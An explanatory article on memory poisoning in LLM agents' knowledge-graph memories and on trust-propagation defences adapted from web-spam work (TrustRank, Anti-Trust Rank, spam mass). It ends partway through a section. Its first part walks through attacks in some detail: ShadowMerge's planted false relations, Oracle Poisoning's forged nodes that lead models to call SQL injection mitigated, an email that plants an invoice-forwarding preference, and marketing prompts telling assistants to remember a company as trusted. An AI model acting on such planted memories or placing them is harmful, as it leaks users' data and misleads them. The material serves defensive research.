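# Trust propagation over knowledge graphs as a defense against agent memory poisoning

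## How does an agent's knowledge graph work, and how is it poisoned?

An AI agent here means a large language model (LLM) that works through a task in steps, calls tools such as search or email, and keeps notes between sessions. Some agents keep those notes as a knowledge graph, in which the nodes are entities (people, drugs, functions in a program) and the labelled edges are relations between them. Each stored fact, also called a triple, has the form (entity, relation type, value). In memory poisoning, an attacker gets false or manipulative content into the agent's lasting memory, and the agent acts on it later, perhaps for a different user. Trust propagation defends against this by scoring how far the agent should rely on each fact. It starts from a few nodes that someone has checked and passes a share of their trust along the edges to whatever they support.

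Older agent memories are flat, meaning they store separate pieces of text and fetch the ones most similar to the question. A graph also stores the connections between facts, so an agent can follow them from one fact to the next. *Graph-based Agent Memory*, a survey of such systems by Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), divides the life of a memory into extraction, storage, retrieval and revision. Each step matters to an attacker, so it helps to follow one sentence through all of them.

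### From a sentence to an answer

Suppose a company gives its staff one assistant with a shared graph memory, and an employee types that Marta Reyes now approves travel for the Lisbon office. After the exchange, the memory software asks an LLM to list the entities and relations in the text. The LLM returns something like (Lisbon office, travel approver, Marta Reyes). *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026) attributes many of the errors in graph memories to entity extraction, and fewer to the graph search that follows.

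The software then merges the new fact into the graph. The graph may already have a node named "Lisbon branch", so the software has to decide whether this is the same place as "Lisbon office". It should also combine relation types that mean the same thing, such as "signs off trips for" and "travel approver". The graph may also already contain (Lisbon office, travel approver, João Pinto), and systems differ in how they handle the earlier approver. Graphiti, an open-source engine from Zep, records the dates when each fact became true and stopped being true, so the agent can still answer a question about who approved travel in February. According to the *Open Source* migration guide for Mem0, another widely used memory framework, its new extraction step only adds memories and never updates or deletes them, so the old and new approvers can both remain in memory.

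A week later, a second employee asks who can approve a flight for the Lisbon team. The software identifies the Lisbon office as a query entity (a node from which retrieval starts), gathers relations near it, and pastes the best ones as text into the LLM's prompt. The LLM writes its answer from that text. It does not see the first employee's message unless the system also stored and retrieved it.

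### How a memory picks what the agent reads

Graphiti searches its facts by meaning and by keyword, then combines the two rankings. It can then rank facts higher if they are close to a chosen node in the graph (Zep, *Searching the Graph*). According to *ElephantBroker* (2026), Graphiti also keeps two other layers, one of raw messages and one of summaries of related clusters.

Mem0 extracts short facts from conversations. When a question comes in, it ranks facts higher if they mention the same entities as the question. The original paper, *Mem0* (2025), proposed versions with and without a graph. The current open-source release no longer connects to an external graph database, and Mem0 now builds the graph inside its hosted platform.

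Microsoft GraphRAG runs a clustering algorithm over the graph and has an LLM summarize each cluster, and the agent reads those summaries.

*From RAG to Memory* (Jiménez Gutiérrez, Shu et al., 2025) describes a fourth approach, HippoRAG 2, which matters most for what follows because its ranking method is closely related to the trust algorithms. An LLM turns every passage of text into triples, and the system adds an edge between two phrases if their embeddings (numerical representations of their meaning) are similar enough. Every passage is also a node, with edges to the phrases the LLM drew from it. To answer a question, the system looks up the triples most similar to it and asks an LLM to discard the irrelevant ones. A random walk then starts from the phrases in the remaining triples and, with an adjustable weight, from the passages themselves. The system gives the LLM the passages where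 the walk spends the most time. On questions that require linking several facts, HippoRAG 2 beat standard retrieval by about 7 points on average.

The walk is personalised PageRank, and one equation defines it:

π = αr + (1 − α)Pᵀπ

- π is a list with one number per node: the share of time the walk spends there.
- r is the restart distribution. It lists the starting nodes and how the walk divides its restarts among them, and its entries add up to 1.
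- α is the restart probability, the chance at each step that the walk jumps back to a starting node.
- P holds the step probabilities. Its entry for nodes i and j is the chance that a walk standing at i moves next to j, which in the simplest case is one divided by the number of edges leaving i. The raised T flips the table, so that each node collects score from the nodes that lead to it.

Since π appears on both sides of the equation, a program solves it by guessing π, computing the right side, and using the result as the next guess until the values barely change.

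In an example graph of three nodes, the Lisbon office has one edge to Marta Reyes and one to João Pinto, and the walk can cross edges in both directions. If the walk restarts only at the Lisbon office, with α = 0.5, the office scores 2/3 and the two people score 1/6 each, so the right approver and the wrong one tie. The score measures how close a node is to the question, and neither P nor r depends on who added an edge.

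### Writers, provenance and poisoning

A writer is any party whose input the memory accepts, including employees, other agents, tools, and any web page the agent reads. Provenance is the record of who wrote an item, which channel it came through, and what it derives from. In the Lisbon example, the provenance of the new relation would be the employee's account, the chat window, and the original message.

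Current agents mostly lack such a record. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, found no robust mechanism for tracking where stored entries came from. They describe four ways outside content can enter memory. The content can explicitly ask the agent to remember something. It can resemble what the agent's standing instructions tell it to save. It can survive when the agent compresses a long session into a summary, using the same prompt for the user's text and text from a stranger's web page. Or the agent can turn a finished task into a reusable procedure that includes the attacker's step.

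The closest familiar attack is prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page and the LLM follows them as if the user had given them. That works only while the text is in the model's context. Poisoning a memory takes a single successful write, because the agent's own retrieval then brings the content back. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel et al., 2026) gives the example of an email which falsely states that the user wants invoices forwarded to a certain address. An agent without memory might leak one invoice, but an agent that stores the claim as a preference might leak every later one, long after the email has left its context.

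OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of common software risks, includes "Memory & Context Poisoning" (ASI06) in its top ten for agentic applications. OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026) gives the example of MemoryTrap, a flaw that Cisco researchers found in the coding agent Claude Code. If a developer copied a project and approved installing its dependencies, the project's content could enter the agent's persistent memory, where it affected other projects and survived reboots. Anthropic closed that path by removing user memories from the system prompt.

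How often a malicious write succeeds depends heavily on the agent. Dash and colleagues ran 3,240 test cases on two agents, OpenClaw and HERMES, with the same underlying model. Malicious content reached OpenClaw's memory in 34% of cases and HERMES's in 67%. Once stored, it changed behaviour in a later session 17% of the time on OpenClaw and 65% on HERMES. Overall, roughly one attempt in twenty changed OpenClaw's later behaviour, compared with two in five for HERMES. HERMES saves more freely and loads a snapshot of its memory into every new session, whereas OpenClaw reads memory only when it calls a search tool. The features that help an agent with long tasks also make it easy to poison. Prompt-injection filters help only partly, because a plain false statement contains no command for them to detect.

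### ShadowMerge: a false relation in the right place

Text that poisons a flat memory often has no effect on a graph, because three steps must succeed first. The extractor must turn the text into a relation, the merging step must attach that relation to the right entity under the right type, and retrieval must return it for the question the attacker cares about. *ShadowMerge* (Luo, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack designed to get through all three steps. It uses a false relation that has the same entity and relation type as a true one but a different value. In the Lisbon example, the false relation would name a third travel approver.

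The attacker in their threat model has an ordinary user account on a service whose users share one graph memory. The attacker cannot inspect the graph, edit it directly or access the victim's session, and has to guess from public knowledge which question a victim will ask and which entity it will bring up. The attacker picks an entity that future questions are likely to activate and a relation type that the memory will probably treat as the same as the true one. The attacker then words the claim so that the extractor picks it up, and sends it as one normal message.

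Luo and colleagues tested this attack in a sandbox, on agents with Mem0's graph memory and three public datasets: medical questions (PubMedQA), shopping (WebShop) and office tools (ToolEmu). Each of the 113 experiments began with 20 unrelated interactions, one true statement about the target entity and one poisoned message. The agent then answered five questions about the target and ten about other things. The attack success rate, the share of target questions on which the agent gave the attacker's answer, was 94.5% on the medical set, 90.0% on shopping and 97.0% on office tools, for an average of 93.8%. The best earlier attack, adapted to the same conditions, reached 43.5%. Accuracy on the unrelated questions was 98.4% without an attack and 97.3% with one, so an operator watching general quality would have noticed little.

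| Stage | ShadowMerge, average over three datasets |
|---|---|
| Extracted as a relation | 95.8% |
| Merged at the target entity | 95.8% |
| Retrieved for the target question | 94.8% |
| Agent gives the attacker's answer | 93.8% |

About two thirds of the failed attacks failed at the first step. Of the false relations that entered the graph, about 98% led to the wrong answer, usually from the top of the retrieved list. Merging and retrieval worked as designed, collecting everything known about an entity and returning it. The best earlier attack failed mainly at retrieval, where its success rate was 57.9%.

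Follow-up runs on a smaller sample show that the attack depends on where the false information is placed in the graph. The full method succeeded 91.3% of the time. Success fell to 56.7% when the team replaced the careful choice of entity with a naive one, and it fell by about as much when they simplified either of the other two parts. Changing the model that answers questions did not noticeably reduce success. A defence that reworded the poisoned message before storage left success at 91.3%, because a paraphrase keeps the entity, the relation type and the false value. On Graphiti, which the team tested only on the office-tool tasks, the attack succeeded 80% of the time.

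A second experiment suggests reading these high numbers with some care. MemoryDojo, the benchmark by Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, adds one malicious instruction to a tool's output and then tests the agent in later sessions with five different memory systems. Graphiti stored the instruction in 98% of runs but returned it in only 33% of later sessions, and the agent did what the attacker wanted in 8% of those sessions. The attack still succeeded at least once in a quarter of the runs. In a banking run that Yang and colleagues inspected, Graphiti kept the raw message word for word, but the facts it returned left out the malicious part. Retrieval fell to 5% when the memory already held about fifty sessions of harmless conversation, even though the team had by then optimised the attack text against each memory system.

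Much of the gap between 80% and 8% comes from differences in experimental set-up. MemoryDojo's attacker plants an instruction, which tends to get lost because Graphiti returns relations. ShadowMerge's attacker plants a relation directly. Luo and colleagues also measured success on questions about the poisoned entity, while MemoryDojo counts every later task, most of which may have nothing to do with the poison. Assuming that users share a memory also favors the attacker, and Dash and colleagues exclude it from their study as a stronger threat model. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) similarly criticizes earlier work, much of which assumes direct access to the memory or tests only agents that the researchers built. The 93.8% is best taken as the success rate of an attacker who shares a fairly small memory with the victim and has guessed the question correctly.

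### Oracle Poisoning: writing straight into the graph

An attacker with write access to the database can skip extraction. *Oracle Poisoning* (Kereopa-Yorke, Diaz and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a production knowledge graph of about 42 million nodes, which records function calls and package dependencies across a large body of software. AI agents query the graph through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. In this deployment, the tools shared one database login, so any authenticated session could write as well as read.

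The researchers designed six scenarios. Five required adding 19 nodes in total, which were later deleted, and the sixth only changed the properties of an existing node. In the most worrying scenario, the researchers added a short chain of functions to the graph, including an input sanitiser that does not exist in the code. Before the change, the agent reported that it could not confirm any protection against SQL injection, a standard attack on databases. Afterwards, it traced the chain and, reasoning soundly from false facts, concluded that the risk appeared to be under control.

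For the measurements the researchers served the same false data to nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google through a real tool call, with 30 trials per model. All 269 valid trials accepted the false claim. A repeat on a live test database gave much the same result. Three details qualify this:

- The question was a direct one, whether SQL injection was mitigated. When the team asked three of the models for an open-ended security analysis, acceptance fell to between 3% and 55%.
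- The forgery had to be competent. Crude names fooled none of the three models tested, and clumsy but reasonable ones fooled 15–32% on a strict count.
- The models mostly rejected planted code patterns that were dangerous on their face, such as hard-coded passwords. They resisted bad content, and had no way of noticing bad provenance.

GPT-5.1 rejected the false data every time it arrived as text in the user's message and accepted it every time it arrived as the result of a tool call.

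Read-only database access blocked this route completely, but it does not stop poison that enters through the normal pipeline. Telling the models in the system prompt to verify tool output had no measurable effect. Asking them more generally to reconsider the evidence did not help either, because they then doubted clean data exactly as often as poisoned data. A second source did help. When three models were given a code search tool that showed no such sanitiser, their acceptance of the poisoned data fell from 100% to between 0% and 25%, in a small test of ten trials per model. This is encouraging for any method that checks a relation against independent evidence, provided the attacker cannot also write to the second source.

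### What has happened outside the laboratory

Attempts to poison assistants' memories are already common, and so far they look more like marketing than sabotage. In 60 days of email traffic, Microsoft (2026) found 50 different prompts from 31 companies that tried to plant a lasting preference in people's AI assistants. Most were behind "Summarize with AI" buttons on ordinary business websites. Clicking a button opened the assistant with a pre-written request to summarise the page and remember the company as a trusted source. Free tools for adding such buttons were promoted as a growth hack. Microsoft counted attempts and reports that their effect varied between assistants and over time, so these figures don't give a success rate.

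None of this involved a knowledge graph. Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues compared their attack with nine related classes and marked only this kind of instruction, planted in an assistant's memory, as seen in the wild. They list poisoning of GraphRAG and of knowledge-graph embeddings as laboratory work. ShadowMerge ran in a sandbox, and Oracle Poisoning touched a production system, but the researchers carried out that attack themselves. The case for defending graph memories therefore rests on demonstrated weakness and a clear commercial motive, not yet on recorded harm.

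Microsoft compares the practice to the manipulation of search results. A company that asks to be remembered as a trusted source wants a standing it has not earned, as link spammers did with search engines. Search engines responded by checking a small number of pages by hand and letting trust spread outward from them. The same defense in a graph memory would change r in the equation above, so that the walk restarts at nodes someone has vetted instead of nodes the question mentions. A graph memory that holds three travel approvers for the Lisbon office needs some basis for choosing among them. Could an agent use a score that spreads from trusted nodes to decide which stored relations to act on?

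## How did TrustRank spread trust from a few vetted pages?

The TrustRank algorithm estimates which web pages are reputable after a person has checked only a few of them. Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen (2004), in *Combating Web Spam with TrustRank*, designed it to counter link farms, which are groups of pages that link to one another to raise a target page's search ranking. TrustRank uses the same kind of random walk that HippoRAG 2 uses to retrieve passages, but starts from different nodes.

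### Why PageRank rewarded link farms

PageRank, Google's original method of ranking pages by their links, is also a case of the equation π = αr + (1 − α)Pᵀπ. On a web of N pages, every entry of its restart distribution r is 1/N. A page scores highly if many pages link to it, and higher still if those pages have high scores themselves. But even a worthless page that nothing links to gets α/N, and it passes most of that on through its links. Someone who owns a thousand empty pages can therefore raise the score of one page by linking them all to it.

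Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina (2005), in *Link Spam Alliances*, worked out the best way to do this. Their model farm has one target page, which the spammer wants people to find, and k boosting pages that exist only to help it. The target scores highest when every boosting page links to the target and to nothing else, the target links back to at least one of them, and any links from outside the farm also point to the target. Its score is then

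π(target) = [(1 − α)λ + α((1 − α)k + 1)/N] / [1 − (1 − α)²]

where λ is the score that reaches the farm through outside links. With no outside links and α = 0.15, this simplifies to (0.85k + 1)/(1.85N), which grows in a straight line with k. A hundred boosting pages lift the target to about 46 times an even share of the total score, and a thousand lift it to about 460 times. The spammer's only limit is the cost of registering and hosting the pages.

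### Good pages seldom link to bad ones

TrustRank relies on the observation that good pages seldom link to bad ones, which Gyöngyi and colleagues call approximate isolation. People who write useful pages have little reason to send readers to spam. The isolation is only approximate because a spammer can, for example, post a link on an unmoderated message board. A link from a good page is therefore evidence that the page it points to is also good. Spammers often link to good pages to make their own look respectable, so trust travels only forward, from a page to the pages it links to. Distrust usually travels the other way, from known spam back to the pages that link to it.

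The method also starts from human judgement. The paper represents this as an oracle, a function O(p) that equals 1 if an expert who examines page p finds it good and 0 if the expert finds it to be spam. Each call to the oracle takes an expert's time, so the aim is to call it on few pages and estimate the answer for the rest.

Ideally, a page's trust score would be the probability that the page is good. If 100 pages had a score of 0.7, an expert who checked them all would find 70 good ones. Gyöngyi and colleagues considered this very hard to achieve and also defined a more modest goal, that a page with a lower score should be less likely to be good. TrustRank scores are meant to rank pages, so a score of 0.45 does not mean a 45% chance that the page is good.

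### Choosing which pages to check

Trust flows out of the seeds, the pages that the expert has found to be good. A seed with no outgoing links is useless, and the best candidates are pages from which a walk can reach much of the web. To find them, TrustRank reverses every link and runs ordinary PageRank on the result. The inverse PageRank of a page p is

s(p) = α/N + (1 − α) Σ s(q)/in(q)

where the sum covers every page q that p links to, and in(q) is the number of pages that link to q. A page does well if it links to many pages that themselves link to many pages. The expert then inspects the top L pages on this list, where L is however many the budget allows. The good ones become seeds, and the spam gets no starting trust.

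This is a shortcut, since finding the set of seeds that reaches the most pages is NP-complete, meaning no fast algorithm is known. Gyöngyi and colleagues also considered picking candidates with high ordinary PageRank, because searchers mostly see those pages. In their tests on synthetic webs, inverse PageRank found slightly more useful seeds.

### How trust weakens on the way

The crudest way to spread trust is to treat every page within M links of a good seed as good. Gyöngyi and colleagues tried this on a toy web of seven pages, with one link from a good page to a spam page. The rule made no mistakes when M was 1 or 2, but it accepted a spam page when M was 3. We can be less sure that a page is good the further it is from the seeds, so trust has to shrink with distance.

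Dampening reduces trust as it spreads by multiplying it by some β below 1 at each link, so a page one link from a seed gets β and a page two links away gets β². Another method is splitting, in which a page divides its trust equally among its outgoing links, on the assumption that people choose links more carefully when they add five than when they add five hundred. If one seed has two outgoing links and another has three, a page that both link to gets 1/2 + 1/3 = 5/6.

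TrustRank uses both, and needs no new machinery for either. In the PageRank equation, the factor 1 − α already dampens the score at every step, and the step probabilities in P already split it. Written out for one page p, the equation is

π(p) = α r(p) + (1 − α) Σ π(q)/out(q)

where the sum covers every page q that links to p, and out(q) is the number of links on q. The only change from PageRank is in r. If the expert has approved m seeds, r(p) is 1/m for each seed and 0 for every other page.

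This made TrustRank easy to adopt, since search engines already had fast PageRank code. The example in *TrustRank*, a page in the documentation of the Python graph library NetworkX, calls the library's PageRank function with a restart vector that covers only the seeds. The meaning of α varies between sources. In NetworkX and the original paper, it is the probability of following a link, usually 0.85, which corresponds to a restart probability of α = 0.15 here.

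### A worked example

Take three honest pages with the links A→B, A→C, B→C and C→A, and a separate farm of two pages, S1 and S2, that link to each other. An expert has checked A and found it good, so A is the only seed. With α = 0.15, the equations are

- A = 0.15 + 0.85 × C
- B = 0.85 × A/2
- C = 0.85 × (A/2 + B)
- S1 = 0.85 × S2
- S2 = 0.85 × S1

The last two equations have only one solution, zero for both. B is 0.425 times A, and substituting that into the third line makes C about 0.786 times A. The first line then becomes A = 0.15 + 0.668A, so A is 0.452, B is 0.192 and C is 0.356.

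A program finds the scores by repeating the calculation, starting with all the trust on A. After one round, A has 0.15 and B and C have 0.425 each. After two, A has 0.511, B has 0.064 and C still has 0.425. The scores settle to three decimal places by the twentieth round, and Gyöngyi and colleagues used twenty rounds.

Ordinary PageRank gives a different picture of the same five pages:

| Page | PageRank, restarts anywhere | TrustRank, restarts at A |
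|---|---|---|
| A | 0.233 | 0.452 |
| B | 0.129 | 0.192 |
| C | 0.238 | 0.356 |
| S1 | 0.200 | 0 |
| S2 | 0.200 | 0 |

Under PageRank, both farm pages outrank B, although no outside page links to them. Under TrustRank, both score zero, and adding a thousand more boosting pages would not change that. The part of the farm formula that grows with k comes from restarts inside the farm, and TrustRank never restarts there. The farm can gain trust only through λ, for instance if C also linked to S1.

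*A Survey on Quantitative Modeling of Trust in Online Social Networks* (2026) notes that pages fewer links away from the seeds generally have higher scores. The example shows that distance isn't the only factor. B and C are both one link from A, but C has nearly twice B's score because B passes all its outgoing trust to C.

A score of zero also doesn't prove that a page is spam. An honest page D with no inbound links would score zero too, like the farm, so a zero could mean either that nobody trusts the page or that nobody has noticed it.

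### The AltaVista experiment

Gyöngyi and colleagues tested TrustRank on all the pages the search engine AltaVista had indexed as of August 2003. They grouped the several billion pages into about 31 million sites and treated two sites as linked if any page on one linked to a page on the other.

The top of the inverse PageRank list was full of spam. Some spammers had copied the entire Open Directory, a large human-edited catalogue of websites, which gave their sites an enormous number of outgoing links. The team took the top 25,000 sites and kept the roughly 7,900 that at least one major web directory listed. They inspected the first 1,250 of these by hand and chose 178 as seeds. Each seed had to be free of spam, and an identifiable body such as a government agency, a university or a company had to control its content, which made it less likely to turn to spam soon.

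To measure the result, they sorted all sites by PageRank and cut the list into 20 buckets, each holding 5% of the total PageRank. The top bucket contained 86 sites and the bottom one 5 million. They drew 50 sites at random from each bucket, and Gyöngyi, who had learned how to evaluate sites by watching search-company specialists, judged all 1,000 by hand. About a quarter were unusable, mostly because they were empty or no longer existed. Of the remaining 748, 613 were good and 135 were spam. The team acknowledged that having an author judge the sites could bias the results, but they could not find an outside expert with enough time.

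They then cut the TrustRank list into buckets of the same sizes. Its top five buckets contained virtually no spam. In the PageRank list, almost 20% of the second bucket was spam, and the share peaked at 50% in the ninth and tenth. TrustRank moved spam sites from PageRank's second bucket down seven buckets on average and left most good sites roughly where they were.

TrustRank did less well further down the list, where spam made up 31% of its eleventh bucket. A search engine that accepted only the sample sites in the top ten buckets would have raised the share of good sites from 82% to 86%, but lost 45% of the good sites. Most of the benefit is at the very top, which is where searchers look. At the bottom, more than 13 million sites had no incoming links, so they all scored zero and TrustRank could not rank them. The percentages for single buckets are rough because each bucket had fewer than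 40 usable sample sites on average.

### Seeds favour their own neighbourhoods

A small seed set distorts the ranking by pushing the seeds themselves toward the top. In every round, each seed receives α divided by the number of seeds, regardless of what links to it. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues measured the effect on about 358,000 mostly Chinese sites in *Larger is Better* (2008). With 50 seeds, each seed was guaranteed 0.003 of the total score, roughly a thousand times what it would get if the score were split evenly among all sites. About 96 of the top 100 results were seeds when the set had 100 seeds, compared with 15 when it had 3,200.

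Jiang and colleagues also compared a small hand-picked seed set with a large automatic one made up of every .gov and .edu site in the crawl. The large set ranked spam lower, without visibly more harm to good sites. The study was short and covered only part of one country's web, but it suggests that a simple rule can replace expert inspection if spammers find the rule hard to satisfy.

More seeds do not help a topic that the seeds barely cover. Wu, Goel and Davison, in *Topical TrustRank* (2006), showed that this bias follows directly from the equation. Suppose the m seeds fall into n topics, with m₁ seeds in one, m₂ in the next, and so on. Running TrustRank separately from each topic's seeds gives n sets of scores, and the ordinary TrustRank score is their weighted average:

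π = (m₁/m)π₁ + (m₂/m)π₂ + … + (mₙ/m)πₙ

If 90 seeds are about sport and 10 are about image processing, trust from the sports seeds counts nine times as much as trust from the image processing seeds. A spammer who tricks the owner of one sports page into adding a link may then get a spam page ranked above honest pages about image processing. Spammers have the most to gain from popular topics, which also tend to have the most seeds.

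Topical TrustRank runs the calculation once per topic and adds the results with equal weight. In the paper's example with eight web pages, one topic has a single seed and the other has two. Ordinary TrustRank gives a trust score of 0.060 to a page one link from the single seed and 0.085 to a page two links from the nearest seeds. Topical TrustRank reverses the order, giving the closer page 0.173 and the more distant one 0.152.

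Wu and colleagues tested this on about 350,000 Swiss sites, of which a local search engine had labelled 3,589 as spam. Their seeds were 20,005 sites from a web directory with 20 topics. They counted how many of the labelled spam sites remained in the top ten of 20 buckets:

| Ranking method | Spam sites in the top ten buckets |
|---|---|
| PageRank | 90 |
| TrustRank | 58 |
| TrustRank with seeds split at random, average of ten runs | 55 |
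| Topical TrustRank | 42 |
| Topical TrustRank with all refinements | 33 |

The random splits, which serve as a control, left between 46 and 74 spam sites, so none did as well as splitting by topic. The refinements in the last row use 326 finer topics, drop the lower-scoring half of each topic's seeds, and give more weight to seeds and topics with high PageRank. Together they left 43.1% fewer spam sites in the top buckets than TrustRank did.

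That percentage amounts to 25 sites, and the team tried out the refinements on the same labelled sites they used to report the gain. With the refinements, spam moved down the ranking by a total of 4,617 bucket positions, barely more than the 4,537 with TrustRank. In a second collection of 65 million pages from 2001, the team had identified 133 spam pages, and the basic topical version reduced the number of these in the top ten buckets from 21 to 17. Topic balance seems to help, mostly near the top of the list, but these tests don't show by how much.

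Wu and colleagues acknowledge that equal weighting raises spam pages in small topics along with the legitimate ones. Large seed sets are also hard to keep clean. The Swiss directory contained 95 of the labelled spam sites, which therefore started out as trusted seeds. Even with 194,000 seed pages, trust never reached about 80% of the pages in the 2001 collection.

### Closeness is not truth

A TrustRank score measures how close a page is to vetted pages, taking into account how many paths lead to it and how many links split the trust along each path. Neither the score nor the expert's check of the seeds measured whether a page's content was true. The expert looked for attempts to deceive search engines, so 13 sites in the AltaVista sample counted as good even though they had no useful content and existed to receive clicks from banner ads.

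*Knowledge-Based Trust* (2015) describes a way to score a site's accuracy directly. Software extracts facts from its pages as triples, and a statistical model estimates how many are true, while allowing for extraction errors. On 2,000 randomly chosen sites, this score was almost unrelated to PageRank. Of 15 popular gossip sites, 14 were in the top 15% by PageRank, and all 15 were in the bottom half for accuracy. The researchers also checked 100 sites with high accuracy scores by hand and judged 85 of them trustworthy, but only 20 of those 85 had a PageRank above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.

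That comparison used PageRank without vetted seeds. TrustRank might do somewhat better, because a careful expert would not choose a gossip site as a seed. But nothing in TrustRank's equation lowers the score of a gossip site that reputable newspapers link to.

Links carry some information about credibility. In *CrediBench*, Kondrup, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained neural networks to predict whether a web domain is reliable, using a graph of 45 million domains from December 2024. With links alone, the best network was right 68.9% of the time, compared with 53.0% for always giving the same answer. Adding page text raised accuracy to 83.6%. Most of the labels came from lists of phishing sites, so the task was mainly to separate malicious domains from legitimate ones.

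A second test by Kondrup and colleagues comes closer to measuring accuracy. It used 11,520 news domains rated by media organisations and fact-checkers, with the ratings combined into a score from 0 to 1. Predictions from links alone were off by 0.128 on average, compared with 0.118 for text alone and 0.167 for always guessing the average score. These networks learned from thousands of labelled domains and did not spread trust from seeds, so the figures are only a rough guide to what a method like TrustRank could infer from links.

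Google appears to use closeness to trusted sources in this limited role. The U.S. Department of Justice's *February 18, 2025 Call with Google Engineer HJ Kim* (2025), notes from the Google search antitrust case, describes PageRank as a single signal "relating to distance from a known good source". That sounds more like TrustRank than the original PageRank, though the public notes don't cover how Google chooses its good sources. The signal feeds into a page quality score, which Google combines with separate measures of how well a page matches the query and what users click on. According to PPC Land's *Google court ruling reveals quality signals derived from webpage content*, the judge also treated PageRank as only one element of the quality score.

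## How is distrust spread, and why is it not simply negative trust?

TrustRank makes little use of the spam that its expert finds. A page judged to be spam gets no starting trust, and the algorithm then treats it like any page the expert hasn't reviewed. Distrust propagation starts from known spam and marks other pages as suspect based on how they connect to it. Giving known spam a score of −1 and running TrustRank's equation unchanged would pass suspicion to the pages that spam links to, when it should go to the pages that link to spam. It would also sometimes turn two judgements of distrust into trust.

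### Suspicion runs backward

Trust spreads forward, from a trusted page to the pages it links to. Distrust spreads backward, from a bad page to the pages that link to it, because authors choose their outgoing links but not their incoming ones. A spammer's link to a university's home page is no evidence against the university, but a link from the university to the spammer would be.

Search marketers knew a method of this kind as BadRank, according to Castillo and Davison's survey *Adversarial Web Search*. Krishnan and Raj published a version in 2006 under the name Anti-Trust Rank. It has four steps:

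1. Rank all pages by ordinary PageRank, have a person inspect pages near the top, and keep the spam as bad seeds. Many pages can reach a high-ranking page in a few links, so suspicion spreads quickly from there.
2. Reverse every link.
3. Run personalised PageRank on the reversed web, restarting at the bad seeds.
4. Sort the pages by score and flag those at the top, or those above a threshold.

The distrust score of a page p is then

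d(p) = α b(p) + (1 − α) Σ d(q)/in(q)

where b(p) is 1/m for each of the m bad seeds and 0 elsewhere. The rest is the inverse PageRank formula that TrustRank uses to find seed candidates, with the same sum over the pages q that p links to.

Krishnan and Raj tested the method on a 2002 crawl of the .uk domain, with 18.5 million pages and about 300 million links. Judging enough pages by hand would have taken too long, so they counted a page as spam if its address contained a string such as "viagra" or "casino". This rule marked 52,285 pages, or 0.28% of the crawl. They used the 40 marked pages with the highest PageRank as the bad seeds. For comparison, they ran TrustRank from 40 good seeds and treated the least trusted pages as predicted spam.

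Anti-Trust Rank found spam with much higher precision than TrustRank, although at most about 40% of the pages it flagged were marked as spam. The spam it found had more than six times the average PageRank of the spam TrustRank found, so searchers were more likely to see it. Using 80 or 120 seeds improved precision substantially.

The true precision may be higher, because the address test misses spam with innocent-looking addresses. But TrustRank was a weak baseline, because its guesses came from pages far from its seeds, where it has little basis for choosing. Krishnan and Raj also don't say whether they left their 40 seeds out of the count. If they didn't, the seeds could account for much of the result in a list of 100 pages.

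### What one careless link does

Anti-Trust Rank relies on good pages seldom linking to bad ones, and a small example shows what happens when one does. Take the five-page web from the TrustRank example, with honest pages A, B and C and farm pages S1 and S2, and add a link from C to S1. An expert has approved A and identified S1 as spam. With α = 0.15, the scores are:

| Page | Trust, restarts at A | Distrust, restarts at S1 | Trust minus distrust |
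|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.23 | 0.24 | −0.01 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.13 | −0.03 |
| C | 0.18 | 0.30 | −0.12 |
| S1 | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.04 |
| S2 | 0.23 | 0.10 | 0.13 |

C made only one bad link but ends up with more distrust than the known spam page, and A ends up with about as much as that page despite making none. Distrust moves from S1 back to C and then circulates among the honest pages, because no other page links to them. Trust that enters the farm likewise stays there, because neither farm page links out. Subtracting distrust from trust therefore ranks the farm highest.

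The problem would be smaller on the real web than in a web of five pages, because distrust would be spread over many more pages. But distrust scores, like trust scores, measure closeness, and an honest page can be close to spam.

### Spam mass: how much of a page's rank comes from spam

Gyöngyi and co-authors proposed a different measure in 2006, called spam mass. PageRank can be broken down by origin, because each page's score is a sum of contributions that began with restarts at the various pages of the web. Let π⁺(p) be the part of page p's score that began at good pages. To compute it, run the PageRank equation with restart entries of 1/N at good pages and 0 at bad ones. The relative spam mass of p is the share that remains:

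m(p) = [π(p) − π⁺(p)] / π(p)

In the five-page web, S1 has a PageRank of 0.382, of which 0.182 comes from honest pages, so its relative mass is 0.52. S2's relative mass is 0.56. A, B and C have a mass of zero, because no link leads from the farm to them. C's careless link to the farm doesn't add to its spam mass, which depends only on the pages that support C, but the link does supply nearly half of S1's PageRank. If the spammer added more boosting pages, S1's PageRank would rise, but so would the share of it that comes from spam.

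Nobody has a complete list of good pages, so a search engine has to estimate π⁺ from a core of known good ones. Castillo and Davison describe this as a TrustRank calculation with a seed set about ten times larger, which should include many kinds of honest site, not only the best. Any good page missing from the core counts as a source of spam. If the core of the five-page web contained only A, the estimate would put A's mass at 0.44, even though A gets no support from spam. Increasing the restarts at core pages to make up for the missing ones corrects this on average, but can overshoot and give pages near the core a negative mass.

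Detection flags a page only if its relative mass and its PageRank both exceed their thresholds. The PageRank threshold is needed because a page with very little PageRank has gained little from spam, however high its relative mass. In the example, a relative mass threshold of 0.5 would catch both farm pages, while 0.55 would catch only S2.

### Combining trust and distrust

*Propagating Trust and Distrust to Demote Web Spam* (Wu, Goel and Davison, 2006) spreads trust forward from good seeds and distrust backward from bad ones, then ranks sites by a weighted difference of the two scores. This demoted more spam than using trust alone.

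They also looked for better ways to divide and combine trust scores. Under TrustRank, a page with a hundred links passes a hundredth of its trust along each, even if an editor chose every link with care. One alternative is to divide by the natural logarithm of the number of links, which would pass about a fifth along each. Another is to pass the full score along every link. When a page receives trust from several others, the amounts can be added, added only up to a cap set by the largest, or replaced by the largest alone. Keeping only the largest makes it harder for a farm to build a high score out of many small contributions. Castillo and Davison report that these alternatives demoted spam better than TrustRank's original rules.

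However, Zhang, Wang and colleagues later observed in *Propagating Both Trust and Distrust with Target Differentiation for Combating Web Spam* that little work had successfully combined good and bad seeds. They attribute this to algorithms that pass on trust or distrust without considering which page receives it. In the five-page web, for example, C gives S1 as much trust as it gives A, even though the expert has already identified S1 as spam.

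### When people say whom they distrust

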